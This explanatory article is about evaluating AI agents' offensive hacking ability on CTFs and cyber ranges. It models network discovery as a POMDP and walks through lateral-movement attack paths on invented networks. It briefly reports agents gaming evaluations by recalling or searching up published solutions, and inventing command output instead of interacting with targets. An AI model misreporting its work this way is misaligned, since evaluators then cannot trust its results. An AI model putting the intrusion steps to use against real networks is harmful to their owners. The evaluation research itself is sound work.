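# Cyber ranges with unknown network topology as tests of whether AI agents adapt

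## Capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which people can practise attacks and defences. Governments and AI companies now also put AI agents on these networks to estimate how much of a break-in a language model could carry out without human help. In the harder versions, the agent receives a goal but no map of the network. It has to work out which machines exist, which ones it can reach and how they are defended, and it has to drop a plan when a route turns out to be closed. An agent adapts when it changes its plan because of something it discovered or something that failed during the attempt.

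Evaluators first tested AI agents on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), self-contained security puzzles whose solution is a hidden string called the flag. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) still describes CTF competitions as the de facto benchmark for AI agents in security. Evaluators later began using cyber ranges, largely to measure what CTF scores leave out.

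### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack anything it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop for acting. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and hands back the output, and the model reads the output and decides what to write next. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, wrote this loop down as three operations that repeat at every time step $t$:

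$$r_t, a_t = \mathrm{Act}(m_t)$$

$$s_t, o_t = \mathrm{Execute}(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(m_t, r_t, o_t)$$

The model takes its memory $m_t$ and produces a response $r_t$, which contains an action $a_t$, usually a command. Running the action changes the environment's state from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$ and yields an observation $o_t$, the text that the command printed. The scaffold then adds the response and the observation to the memory. The model's only information about the target comes from its opening instructions, its training and these observations.

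So it matters what the memory keeps. The Cybench agent kept its opening instructions and the last three rounds. A password found in round two was gone from memory by round six, unless the model had copied it into the running log that the scaffold told it to keep. Each attempt ended after 15 rounds, and most models were limited to 6,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 2,000 of output per response. That is enough for a puzzle but far too little for a sizeable network. Token budgets, which limit how much text a model may read and write in one attempt, have since grown much larger. In the spring of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at a cyber range, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

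### An office network

Every machine on a network, whether a laptop, a printer or a server, is a host. At an accountancy firm with thirty staff, for example, a technician might divide the hosts into two subnets, which are sections of the network separated by a firewall that allows some connections and blocks the rest. The laptops and the printer are in one subnet, and the payroll server is in the other. The firewall accepts connections to the payroll server only from the technician's workstation. Staff identify themselves to these machines with credentials, such as passwords, cryptographic keys and stored login tokens.

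Suppose an attacker has taken over the receptionist's laptop through a deceptive email. The laptop is now a foothold, a host that the attacker controls and can act from. A scan from the laptop finds the other laptops, the printer and the technician's workstation, but not the payroll server, because the firewall drops the scan. On the laptop, the attacker recovers a password that the technician typed in last month while installing a program, and uses it to take over the technician's workstation. Using one foothold to gain control of another host is called lateral movement. It also changes which hosts the attacker can see, and a second scan, run from the workstation, finds the payroll server.

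An attack path is an ordered series of steps, like the one here from the laptop to the stored password, the workstation and finally the payroll server. A network's topology is which hosts exist, how they are grouped and which can reach which. Evaluators hide different amounts of it from the agent in different tests. In this example, the attacker learned the topology piece by piece while moving through the network. If the technician had changed the password in the meantime, the attacker would have had to notice that the route no longer worked and go back to the printer or the other laptops.

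### Capture-the-flag challenges

Most CTFs turn one step of a story like this into a puzzle. The player gets the address of a vulnerable server, sometimes with a bundle of files, and has to find the flag. The puzzles come from cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its finished form) and a few other fields. In one Cybench task, the target is a website that requires a one-time password as well as a username and password. The agent gets a copy of the site's code, where it can find an account that the developers left exposed and a programming error in the one-time-password check. It needs both to log in. The copy contains only a dummy flag, so the agent has to get the real one from the live server.

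Such a test needs little equipment. The agent works in one container, a software package that behaves like a small separate computer. The target runs in another container, or a few, on a network where every machine can connect to every other. A program marks the attempt by comparing the string the agent submits with the correct one.

Automatic grading made the format attractive to AISI, which often has only a short time with a new model before its release. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk given in February 2025, Mahmoud Ghanem described how the institute decided early to rely on automatically graded tests. It went almost directly from question-and-answer sets, the usual method in 2023, to CTFs. Public competitions also provide a human baseline, because hundreds of people have tried the same challenge and the organisers know how long they took. However, players often publish their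 solutions, and a model may have read them in training. Zhang and colleagues report that, on another dataset, a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on a competition's 2022 finals but scored no points on the 2023 finals, which postdated its training data. AISI had commissioned its own challenges even before it adapted public ones because, Ghanem said, it had a better idea than competition organisers of the risks it wanted to model. Custom challenges come without a human baseline, so AISI has had to get people to solve them as well.

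Cybench became the best-known public set. It contains 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It measures difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Zhang and colleagues also broke each task into subtasks, smaller questions with their own answers, so that an agent could earn partial credit.

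Of the eight models tested in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of 40 tasks (17.5%) on a single unaided attempt. Without help, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest humans more than 11 minutes. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 46.8% on the subtasks but solved only 10% of the whole tasks. Part of that gap must come from the subtask questions themselves, since asking which file contains the account credentials tells the agent that some file does. But these hints did little to help models solve whole tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer with them than without. The models were held back mainly by a lack of skill at the puzzles, and less by not knowing where to look.

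That diagnosis is now out of date. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks, and the model succeeded every time. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models and questioned whether to keep reporting CTF results at all. AISI's own challenges are also becoming too easy. No model could complete its expert-level CTFs before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts. By May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), the newest models were close to 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's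 AI Index on the general pattern that evaluations meant to stay hard for years reach their ceiling within months.

### Agents against human teams

A public contest a year earlier had already shown how fast AI agents were approaching that ceiling and how much a CTF score depends on the choice of puzzles. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, held it with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and competitions. Petrov and Volkov (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that evaluators often underestimate a model because they have built a poor scaffold for it. On one older CTF benchmark, GPT-4o's reported success rate was at most 40% until five weeks of work on the scaffold raised it to 92%. The contest offered a prize in the hope that outsiders would do that kind of work.

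The contest ran for 48 hours on 14–16 March 2025 and offered 20 challenges. Of the 403 registered teams, 158 solved at least one challenge. Six of those 158 were AI teams, which fielded seven agents between them. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best finished 20th overall. The result surprised the organisers, who had aimed for a difficulty at which their own agent would solve about half the challenges.

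But they had also deliberately made the contest easy for the agents. Every challenge came from cryptography or reverse engineering, and an agent could solve it on its own computer without contacting another machine. A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box competition. Its 62 challenges were more varied, and about two-thirds required interaction with external machines. The strongest agent solved 20. Palisade's adaptation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved only 5, after solving 19 out of 20 in the first contest. Petrov and Volkov attribute this drop to a scaffold that they had not designed for external machines. The challenges were probably harder as well, so the drop can't be attributed to networking alone. Still, an agent could get a near-perfect score in the March 2025 contest while barely being able to operate a remote computer.

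Press accounts of the first contest differ from this. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) places it in April, counts all 403 teams as human, and says that people far outperformed the agents on the final multi-step challenges. Petrov and Volkov report no such finding. The organisers' paper is the more reliable source, since the article announces a product that Hack The Box sells for testing agents on more complex targets. But Hack The Box supplied the contest's challenges, so its description of them as easy by its own standards deserves some weight.

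### Cyber ranges

In the 2000s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed a National Cyber Range modelled partly on the Army's training centre at Fort Irwin, where units fight mock battles on instrumented ground. Commanders distrusted cyber weapons that nobody had tested under controlled conditions, and the range would allow repeatable tests. Its designers initially planned fewer than 1,000 machines and cared more about careful measurement than size. The US Defense Department still uses the resulting complex to test systems, rehearse missions and train staff. Other ranges serve schools and companies, and Ghanem thinks human training is probably the biggest market.

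AISI found few existing ranges that suited language models. Some dated from a time when the AI under test was a reinforcement-learning program that chose from a short menu of moves. Training ranges tended to demonstrate one weakness at a time and did little to confuse the player about what to try next. AISI wanted networks that resembled the systems it was worried about, in which an agent would have to backtrack or use something it had learned in one part of the network in another, so it built its own. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two of them: The Last Ones, a corporate network with a 32-step attack path, and Cooling Tower, an industrial control system with a 7-step path. AISI reported that a model had completed both by May 2026. Ghanem said that his institute's ranges start from the assumption that the attacker already has initial access.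 In the office example, the deceptive email has already succeeded before the test begins.

### What CTFs leave out

Ghanem's first objection to CTFs is that many run only on Linux servers, while corporate networks are full of Windows machines and industrial plants use other systems. An agent could do well on every Linux challenge and still fail in an ordinary company's network. He also objects that finding a string is a poor substitute for doing damage. A real intruder may have to get stolen data out of the network, or understand how a system connects to physical equipment well enough to affect it.

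His complaint about layout is the most relevant to adaptation. On a flat network, one scan shows everything. If the accountancy firm had such a network, the payroll server would appear in the first minute and the technician's workstation would no longer be important, which would remove half the attack. CTFs also contain few serious red herrings, so an agent that pursues whatever it sees will seldom waste much effort. And they require little reconnaissance, the patient work of finding out what is there. Ghanem thinks this is because reconnaissance is boring and nobody would make competition players do it. He suspects that models and humans also differ in reconnaissance in ways worth measuring.

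Companies also monitor their networks, and an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose everything gained so far. Ghanem said stealth is probably the first thing he would want to check in an agent, and CTFs that model good monitoring are very hard to find.

He conceded that each of these faults can be fixed within the format. One can attach a monitor to a CTF, add decoy hosts, move it to another operating system or require further steps after the flag. In his view, the faults are habits that builders copy from one another, not requirements of a CTF. A CTF with all these repairs is a small cyber range, so the two formats differ only in degree. Ranges can also resemble CTFs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a range that measures progress by nine flags along the attack. In Zero Energy, the hardened range whose results AISI published in December 2026, the agent won by recovering a string,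 as in a CTF. The string was the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

The early ranges had many hosts, barriers between them, and a long path to the goal, but moving to ranges did not fix every fault at once. More than a year after Ghanem's talk, AISI acknowledged in its report on Mythos Preview that its ranges had no active defenders and that models were not penalized for actions that would trigger an alert. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for evaluations that go beyond CTFs and passive targets to include active defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI team to respond.

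Good ranges are scarce because they are hard to build. Connecting two containers is quick, but a range needs firewalls between its sections, hosts with different operating systems, and defensive tools that behave as they would in a company. AISI considered extending its container software but chose to run full virtual machines on its own physical servers, because Windows machines and realistic monitoring would have remained awkward with containers. The contents of a range must also be connected in believable ways. Ghanem gives the example of a document on one machine that reveals the structure of another part of the network. A program that assembles ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses can produce many possible routes, but it has trouble producing that sort of clue. Most of the people who could design one by hand have jobs defending real networks. Zero Energy took five months to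 design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Besides costing less, CTFs produce failures that are easier to interpret than those on a range. Each CTF tests a skill in isolation, so a failure points to the missing skill. When Mythos Preview first failed the Cooling Tower range, it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the attempt revealed almost nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Zhang and colleagues defend carefully chosen CTFs as effective proxies for real hacking, but grant that real attacks may chain many weaknesses together.

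| | CTF challenge | Cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One server or a handful of containers, mostly Linux | Many hosts in separate subnets, often including Windows |
| What a first scan shows | Usually every machine | Only what the current foothold can reach |
| What the agent must do | Usually apply one skill | Explore, move between hosts and combine skills over many steps |
| Proof of success | The submitted string matches the flag | Control of a key system, stolen data or disrupted equipment; often flags as well |
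| Human yardstick | Solve times from competitions | Often an expert estimate, such as 20 hours for The Last Ones |
| Monitoring | Rare | Possible, though absent from AISI's early ranges |
| What a failure reveals | Which skill is missing | Where the agent stopped, but little about the steps beyond |

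## What it means for a network's layout to be unknown

A network's layout, or topology, is unknown to an agent as long as more than one layout fits the agent's instructions and what it has observed. By this definition, an agent can know part of the layout and learn more during an attempt. It might start with a single address, find ten hosts within an hour, and still not know whether another subnet lies behind the last firewall.

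Evaluators can withhold more than the layout. Four kinds of information may be missing at the start:

- Which hosts exist: how many machines there are, and at which addresses.
- Which hosts can reach which: how the subnets divide them, and what the firewalls let through.
- What weaknesses and credentials the hosts hold: outdated software, careless settings, stored passwords.
- What defences are running: programs that block or report suspicious activity, and people who read the reports.

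A network's layout consists only of its hosts and the connections between them. An agent with a perfect map may still not know which server runs outdated software, and an agent with a stolen password may not know which hosts accept it.

The line between connections and credentials is partly a convention. *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013), a study of automated penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a network with its owner's permission to find weak points, suggests modelling a password stored on one host that gives access to another as an unfiltered link between the two. Firewalls are similarly ambiguous. Their rules belong to the layout here because they determine which host can reach which, although people usually call firewalls defences.

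### Why one scan is not enough

A scan sends messages to a set of addresses and records which ones reply. Sarraute and colleagues give every machine one of three statuses: controlled, reached or not reached. A machine counts as reached if it shares a subnet with a controlled machine, or if a firewall links its subnet to one that contains a controlled machine. The firewall may still block a scan of a reached machine, as it did for the payroll server in the office example, so the attacker gets no reply.

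A blocked host and an empty address both produce no reply, so the agent often can't tell which one it has scanned. To find out, it has to take over another machine and scan from there. The agent therefore has to carry out part of the attack before it can finish mapping the network.

### A network of fifteen hosts

An invented company has 15 hosts in three subnets. The outer subnet has a laptop (A1), a print server (A2) and a file server (A3). The middle subnet has seven application servers, B1 to B7. The inner subnet has five hosts, C1 to C5, and the customer database is on C4. Hosts within a subnet can all reach each other. Between subnets, the firewalls let only A3 connect to the middle hosts and only B5 connect to the inner ones. The agent starts with control of A1 and has instructions to reach the customer database, but it doesn't know how many hosts there are.

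The scan from A1 finds A2 and A3. Nothing about them suggests which is the better route, so the agent picks A2, takes it over and scans again. It sees only A1 and A3, and A2 holds no passwords, so the agent goes back and takes over A3. A scan from there shows seven new hosts. A3 also stores an administrator's password that works throughout the middle subnet.

Now the agent can take over any of the seven, but the scan doesn't show which one leads further. The agent tries B2. A scan from there shows nothing new, but B2 holds a backup schedule that lists B5 as the machine that copies the customer database every night. The agent takes over B5 and sees the inner subnet. It then gets into C4 with the login that B5 keeps for the nightly copy.

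| After this step | Hosts controlled | Hosts seen but not controlled | Hosts not yet seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan from A1 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Take over A2 and scan | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Take over A3 and scan | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Take over B2 and scan | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Take over B5 and scan | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Log in to C4 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Only the builder of the network can fill in the last column. The agent can't tell when that column reaches zero, because a scan from C4 that showed nothing new would look the same whether there was no fourth subnet or one that C4 couldn't reach.

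Taking over A2 revealed no new hosts, but it left A3 as the only remaining way out of the outer subnet. An agent that keeps scanning from A2 after this has the information it needs to move on but fails to adapt. The step through B2 was useful in another way, because the clue came from a document rather than a scan.

### Why the agent cannot list every layout

In principle, an agent could write down every possible layout in advance and prepare a plan for each. Five hosts form 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, and in each pair the first host either can or can't reach the second. That gives

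$$2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

patterns of one-way reachability. For $n$ hosts the number is $2^{n(n-1)}$, which for the 15 hosts above is $2^{210}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{63}$. And this count assumes that the agent knows how many hosts there are.

Most of these patterns would make no sense as company networks, so an agent that knows how administrators use subnets and firewalls can ignore nearly all of them. Suppose the agent knew which of the three subnets each host belonged to, and assumed that each subnet as a whole either can or can't connect to each of the others. There are six one-way links between subnets, so only $2^6 = 64$ layouts would remain. The true layout isn't one of them, because the company's firewalls admit individual hosts rather than whole subnets. The agent needs assumptions to make the problem manageable, but it also has to be ready to drop them when they turn out to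 be wrong.

### States, observations and beliefs

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice in which the agent always sees the current state of the world. "Markov" means, as *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) explains, that once the current state is given, nothing else about the past affects what happens next. An agent inside an unfamiliar network doesn't see the state. Its situation calls for a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (2013), an earlier paper by Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, applied to penetration testing. With $\Omega$ for the set of observations, a POMDP is a tuple

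$$\langle S, A, \Omega, T, O, r, b_0 \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of possible states and $A$ the set of actions, such as scanning a host or trying to take it over. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability that the agent then observes $o$. The reward $r$ is the value of a captured machine minus penalties for time and for the risk of detection. The initial belief $b_0$ is the probability the agent assigns to each state before it acts.

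After each action and observation, the agent revises its belief with Bayes' rule:

$$b^{a,o}(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)} \sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum is the probability of ending up in $s'$ after the action. Multiplying by $O(s',a,o)$ gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and dividing by $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$ makes the new probabilities add up to one.

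In the invented company, suppose that before touching A2 the agent considers four possibilities for the way out of the outer subnet. It gives 40% to A2 alone, 40% to A3 alone, 10% to both and 10% to neither, so the chance that A3 leads further is 50%. Then the scan from A2 shows nothing new. If the agent trusts the scan, it can rule out "A2 alone" and "both". The other two possibilities, "A3 alone" and "neither", had 40% and 10%, and dividing each by their total of 50% gives 80% for A3 and 20% for no exit. The failure on A2 has therefore raised the chance that A3 leads further from 50% to 80%.

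A failed attack can also make another one less worth trying. In an example from *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, an attacker knows two ways to take over a machine, and the same protection mechanism would defeat both. Success adds 100 to the attacker's reward, and every action subtracts 10. At first the second method has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10, and it is worth trying. If the first method fails, the protection is probably switched on, so the second method's chance of working drops to about 5% and its expected value to −5. The best policy is then to give up on the second method and look for an attack that the protection doesn't stop.

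A policy is a rule that maps beliefs to actions. An agent adapts when an observation changes its belief and the new belief leads it to act differently than it otherwise would have. A fixed script is also a policy, but its next action is the same whatever the agent has seen.

If the initial belief $b_0$ gives the true layout a probability of zero, every later belief does too, because Bayes' rule only multiplies and rescales existing probabilities. The agent that considered just 64 layouts could scan forever without identifying the true one if it was not among them. It would have to add layouts to its list, which Bayes' rule cannot do.

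### What the early models left out

The two papers by Sarraute and colleagues treat the network's layout as known. They model a commercial tool that a company runs regularly on its own network. Such a tool has a record of the machines and firewalls, which seldom change, but not an up-to-date record of what every employee has installed. So the hidden part of the state is the software on each machine, and the models contain no action for discovering a host.

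The survey *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) lists a known network graph and known host configurations as two separate assumptions. Hoffmann writes that in the general case, the attacker's belief covers both possible graphs and possible configurations. But he recommends keeping the assumption of a known graph because probabilities over layouts are hard to specify and reason with.

Dropping that assumption requires a larger state. For the networks discussed here, one can write it as

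$$s = (G, c, d, x)$$

where $G$ is the layout, $c$ the weaknesses and credentials, $d$ the defences and $x$ the progress of the attack so far. The agent's belief about the layout alone is the sum over everything else:

$$b(G) = \sum_{c,d,x} b(G,c,d,x)$$

If the initial belief $b$ gives a nonzero probability to every layout $G$ that the instructions allow, the layout is unknown as long as $b(G) < 1$ for every $G$.

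Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of realistic size. Even with the layout given, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of machines. In the small example with two attack methods, a single machine has 18 possible configurations before the attacker controls it. Fifteen such machines have $18^{15}$ combinations, or nearly seven billion billion. The solver that Sarraute and colleagues used in their first paper ran out of memory at eight machines, on a computer with 3 GB of RAM. A modern computer could handle only somewhat larger networks, because each added machine multiplies the number of states. In their second paper, they solved a POMDP for one machine at a time and combined the results into an attack on the whole network.

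The initial belief is also hard to supply. Sarraute and colleagues started from the results of the previous test and estimated which programs users had updated since. Hoffmann thought an ideal model should capture what real hackers know beforehand, but saw how to obtain such a belief as a wide-open question.

Language models get around both problems without solving them. Training on many descriptions of company networks gives a model a rough initial belief that nobody had to write down, and the text in its memory takes the place of a table of probabilities. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that language models cope well with uncertainty because they can ignore parts of this text that no longer hold, for instance after a failed attack locks an account or crashes a server. A rule-based program has to delete such entries explicitly. The argument is plausible,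 but a model can also ignore text that is still correct, and nothing in the text forces it to lower its estimate of a route that has just failed.

### Luck or hidden fact

Hoffmann's objection to a simpler model than the POMDP helps to explain what adaptation requires. The simpler model drops the hidden configurations and gives each attack a fixed probability of success, say 30%. Each attempt is then independent of the others, like a roll of a die, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts on the same machine is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, about 97%.

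If a machine lacks the weakness an attack exploits, the attack will fail the tenth time for the same reason as the first. In Hoffmann's standard case, the hidden configuration determines the outcome and doesn't change during the attack, so repeating an identical attempt is pointless. In the model that needs less computation, he accounts for this by allowing each attack only once per target. An agent that repeats a failed step without changing anything is acting as if the failure were due to chance rather than the network's configuration.

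### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a diagram of the states an attacker can reach and the actions that link them. Each action has preconditions and effects. To take over B5 in the invented company, an attacker needs the administrator's password and control of a host that can reach B5, and the effect is control of B5. Hoffmann traces the idea to 1998 and notes that the term has since been used for several things, from a simple list of possible actions to a map of every state they can lead to. In most versions, the attacker never loses anything already gained.

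Drawing such a graph requires knowing the network. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this requirement as the reason researchers turned to POMDPs. Planning an attack is much easier with full knowledge of the network. In the simplest commercial model Hoffmann describes, which has a single target host, the best attack is a shortest path through a graph. In the invented company, that path runs from A1 through A3 and B5 to C4. It skips A2 and B2 and takes three takeovers, where the exploring agent needed five.

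Hoffmann also describes a case in between, based on the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a driver has a road map but discovers only on the way which roads are blocked. In his "Canadian Hacker Problem", the attacker knows all the connections but can find out whether each one is usable only by trying it. The attacker never has to backtrack as the driver does, because every captured host remains available as a starting point. The attacker still has to change plans even though the layout is fully known, so an unknown layout is only one of several reasons to adapt. An agent may be good at dealing with blocked routes but poor at finding new hosts.

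Range builders still use attack graphs as answer keys. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 multi-host networks and based their reference solutions on attack graphs. They define a task as a sequence of commands that leads to a state in the graph, such as access to a server, so they can check which tasks an agent has completed. But even the builders' graph may be incomplete. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which assembles ranges automatically, confirmed that each range contained at least one working path but did not claim that there were no others.

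### What simulators hide

Researchers usually use simulators to train reinforcement-learning programs to attack networks. These simulators represent hosts as data instead of running them. Several model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), but they differ in how much information they hide from the program.

In the partially observable mode of NASim, an open-source network attack simulator, the layout is only partly unknown. The agent starts without knowing the location, configuration or value of any host, and each action returns information only about the features it directly concerns. But according to NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*, the agent does have the network address of every host, because its list of available actions includes the addresses. The developers included them to keep the number of actions fixed. The agent therefore knows which hosts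 exist before its first scan, although finding them can be part of the work in a real network.

C-CyberBattleSim, an extension of Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim, is closer to the invented company. According to its *POMDP Formulation*, the agent starts out owning one node and discovers the others by acting. The scenarios also vary in size and in where the weaknesses are.

An agent built on a language model writes its own commands, so it doesn't need a list of actions that might reveal which hosts exist. But its instructions can still reveal part of the layout, for example if an evaluator names the subnets to attack or mentions that the database is on the fourth server.

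### Borderline cases

On a flat network of unknown machines, like those in the CTFs that Ghanem criticised, the layout is unknown only until the first scan. The agent may still have to try many weaknesses before one works, which can take a lot of adaptation, but almost none of it is in response to the layout.

An evaluator can also give the agent a map of a segmented network. The ranges made with RangeFactory come with three levels of information. At the lowest level, the agent receives an entry address and a goal. The next adds the topology, and the highest adds the services on the target hosts, their known vulnerabilities and the credentials the agent will need. At the middle level, the agent knows the layout, but segmentation still keeps it from reaching the deeper hosts until it has captured the ones in front of them. Jiang and colleagues could measure how much the map helped by comparing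 the two lower levels, but not whether the benefit came from the list of hosts or from the connections between them.

A layout may also be hidden from the agent but identical in every run. *NASimJax* (2026), which presents a simulator for training attack policies, provides suitable notation in the form of a contextual POMDP. A context $c$, which here stands for the layout, is drawn once per attempt from a distribution $p(c)$ and then stays fixed. The goal is a policy $\pi$ that does well on average over the contexts:

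$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_0 \mid c]\,\big]$$

where $G_0$ is the total reward of an attempt. If $p(c)$ puts all its weight on one layout, the average covers a single network, and a memorised sequence of steps can score as well as real exploration. For an agent that has never encountered the network and keeps no notes between runs, the layout is nonetheless unknown every time. For one that trained on it, or whose model remembers a published solution, it isn't. Whether a layout is unknown therefore depends on the agent as well as on the range.

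The hardest case is a network that changes during the attempt. A defender might close a connection or reset a password, making an earlier correct observation false. *POMDP + Information-Decay* (Schwartz, Kurniawati and El-Mahassni, 2020) represents this with a number $d$, the probability that the defender changes a given property of the network in one step. Suppose an agent has just confirmed that a connection is open, and $d$ is 5%. One step later, it should be 95% confident that the connection is still open. After ten steps without checking, its confidence should be down to about 67%, since the defender may have closed the connection, or closed and reopened it.

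This partly reverses the advice about repetition. An agent gains nothing by repeating the same scan from the same place on an unchanging network, but it may need to do so on a changing one. An evaluator therefore has to know whether the network was changing before counting repeated actions as a failure to adapt. Schwartz and colleagues also built a version that estimates $d$ during the attack, and in simulations both versions did better than an earlier POMDP attacker that ignored the defender. However, their defender is very simple. It changes each property independently and at random rather than to counter the attacker's plan. Sarraute and colleagues had already noted that once an administrator fights back, the problem becomes an adversarial game.

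## What would show that an agent adapts

An agent adapts when it changes its plan because of a discovery or a failure. The causal link is the hard part to check, because an agent that moves to another host after a failure might have moved there anyway.

In the invented company with 15 hosts, the agent read a backup schedule on B2 and went straight to B5, the machine listed in the schedule. An evaluator could test whether the schedule mattered by restoring the range to the moment before the agent opened the file and changing B5 to B6 in the schedule. An agent that adapts would go to B6. If it still went to B5, the schedule was not why it chose that machine. Without a replay like this, the evaluator has only the transcript, which records what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the output it received.

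### Five acts and the traces they leave

Adaptation includes several kinds of behavior, and an agent can be good at some and poor at others. Each kind leaves evidence in the transcript, but something other than adaptation can usually produce the same evidence.

| Act | Trace in the transcript | What else could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking missing information | A scan or an opened file, followed by a choice that uses the result | Routine reconnaissance that the agent would do on any network |
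| Revising a belief | After an observation, the agent ranks its options differently and acts on the new ranking | An explanation that the agent writes down and then ignores |
| Leaving a dead end | Attempts on one route stop and work on another begins | A fixed limit on attempts, or giving up too early |
| Reusing a finding elsewhere | A password from one host's output appears in a command aimed at another host | Trying every password on every host |
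| Repairing a failed tool or method | An error message, then a changed command with the same purpose | Random changes until one works |

Reuse is the easiest to check, because a program can search the transcript for the password. Singer and colleagues describe an example on a network modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 took over a web server that turned out to be a dead end. It then took over a second web server, found stored login details there and reused them to get into the databases.

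Beliefs are the hardest to assess, because the model's written reasoning may not match what drives its actions. A revised belief can also be wrong. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often blame a failure on an unrelated task and then abandon a route that would have worked. By the definition above, such an agent has adapted, though badly, and it would get full credit if adaptation were scored by counting changed plans.

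The right response to a failed attempt depends on why it failed. MazeRunner, a penetration-testing system, has one agent for planning, one for executing the plan and one for reviewing failures. The reviewer decides whether the route was wrong, the execution was faulty or a prerequisite was missing. The planner then switches to another route, corrects the step or obtains the prerequisite. In one run, the system downloaded a faulty attack script and switched tools after the first failure. Much later, it combined scattered findings, including database credentials from a configuration file, to take full control of the machine, although a person had helped with one password-cracking step.

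Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 transcripts of failed attempts, 40 from each of five systems, for things the agents failed to do. Two researchers classified the failures independently and then settled their disagreements. In 42% of the failures, the agent lacked a tool or some knowledge, or it described a sound approach and then got a command wrong or misread the output. In the other 58%, the agent had already used its tools successfully but then failed in one of four ways. Some agents forgot credentials they had found earlier (18% of all failures), and some committed to one route before looking for easier ones (16%). Others balanced scouting and attacking poorly, for instance by scanning without ever acting on the results (12%), or completed separate stages without connecting them (12%).

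The mix of failures changed with the length of the attack. Better tools would have resolved 68% of the failures on web challenges of one to three steps. On a five-host Windows network that needed five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted regardless of the tools. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, is based on a similar observation that models that do well on separate tasks often fail to put them in sequence, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors.

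### The argument from a solved range

Reading transcripts is slow, so it is tempting to infer adaptation from the result alone. The inference runs as follows:

1. Nobody gave the agent the route.
2. An agent without the route could find it only by revising its plans.
3. The agent found the route.
4. Therefore, the agent adapted.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who doubts it has to reject a premise. The first premise is false if the model remembered a published solution. The second is false if exhaustive search or a run of lucky guesses would have been enough. The third is doubtful if the expertise was in the scaffold (the software around the model), because then it is unclear whether the model or the scaffold's developers found the route.

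### Recall of a published range

Li and colleagues saw models recognise targets from two public collections and quickly recall known solutions. An agent with internet access can also look solutions up. Li and colleagues allege that PentestGPT v2, Deng and colleagues' system, did this in its original evaluation, and they say this is why it scored much lower in their own tests. Deng and colleagues kept published solutions out of the system's knowledge base, but that would not have stopped it from searching the web.

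*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, describes another form of recall, in which a model sometimes writes a command and then invents the output without interacting with the target. On one older set of CTFs, this happened in as many as 38.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcripts. Some of the invented output contained real solutions that the model had presumably seen in training.

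Recall of this kind can leave a trace, because the agent may use a fact before observing it. For example, if a command contains a password that appears in no earlier output, the agent either guessed it or already knew it. Peng and colleagues report that researchers have searched command logs for facts used before they were observed.

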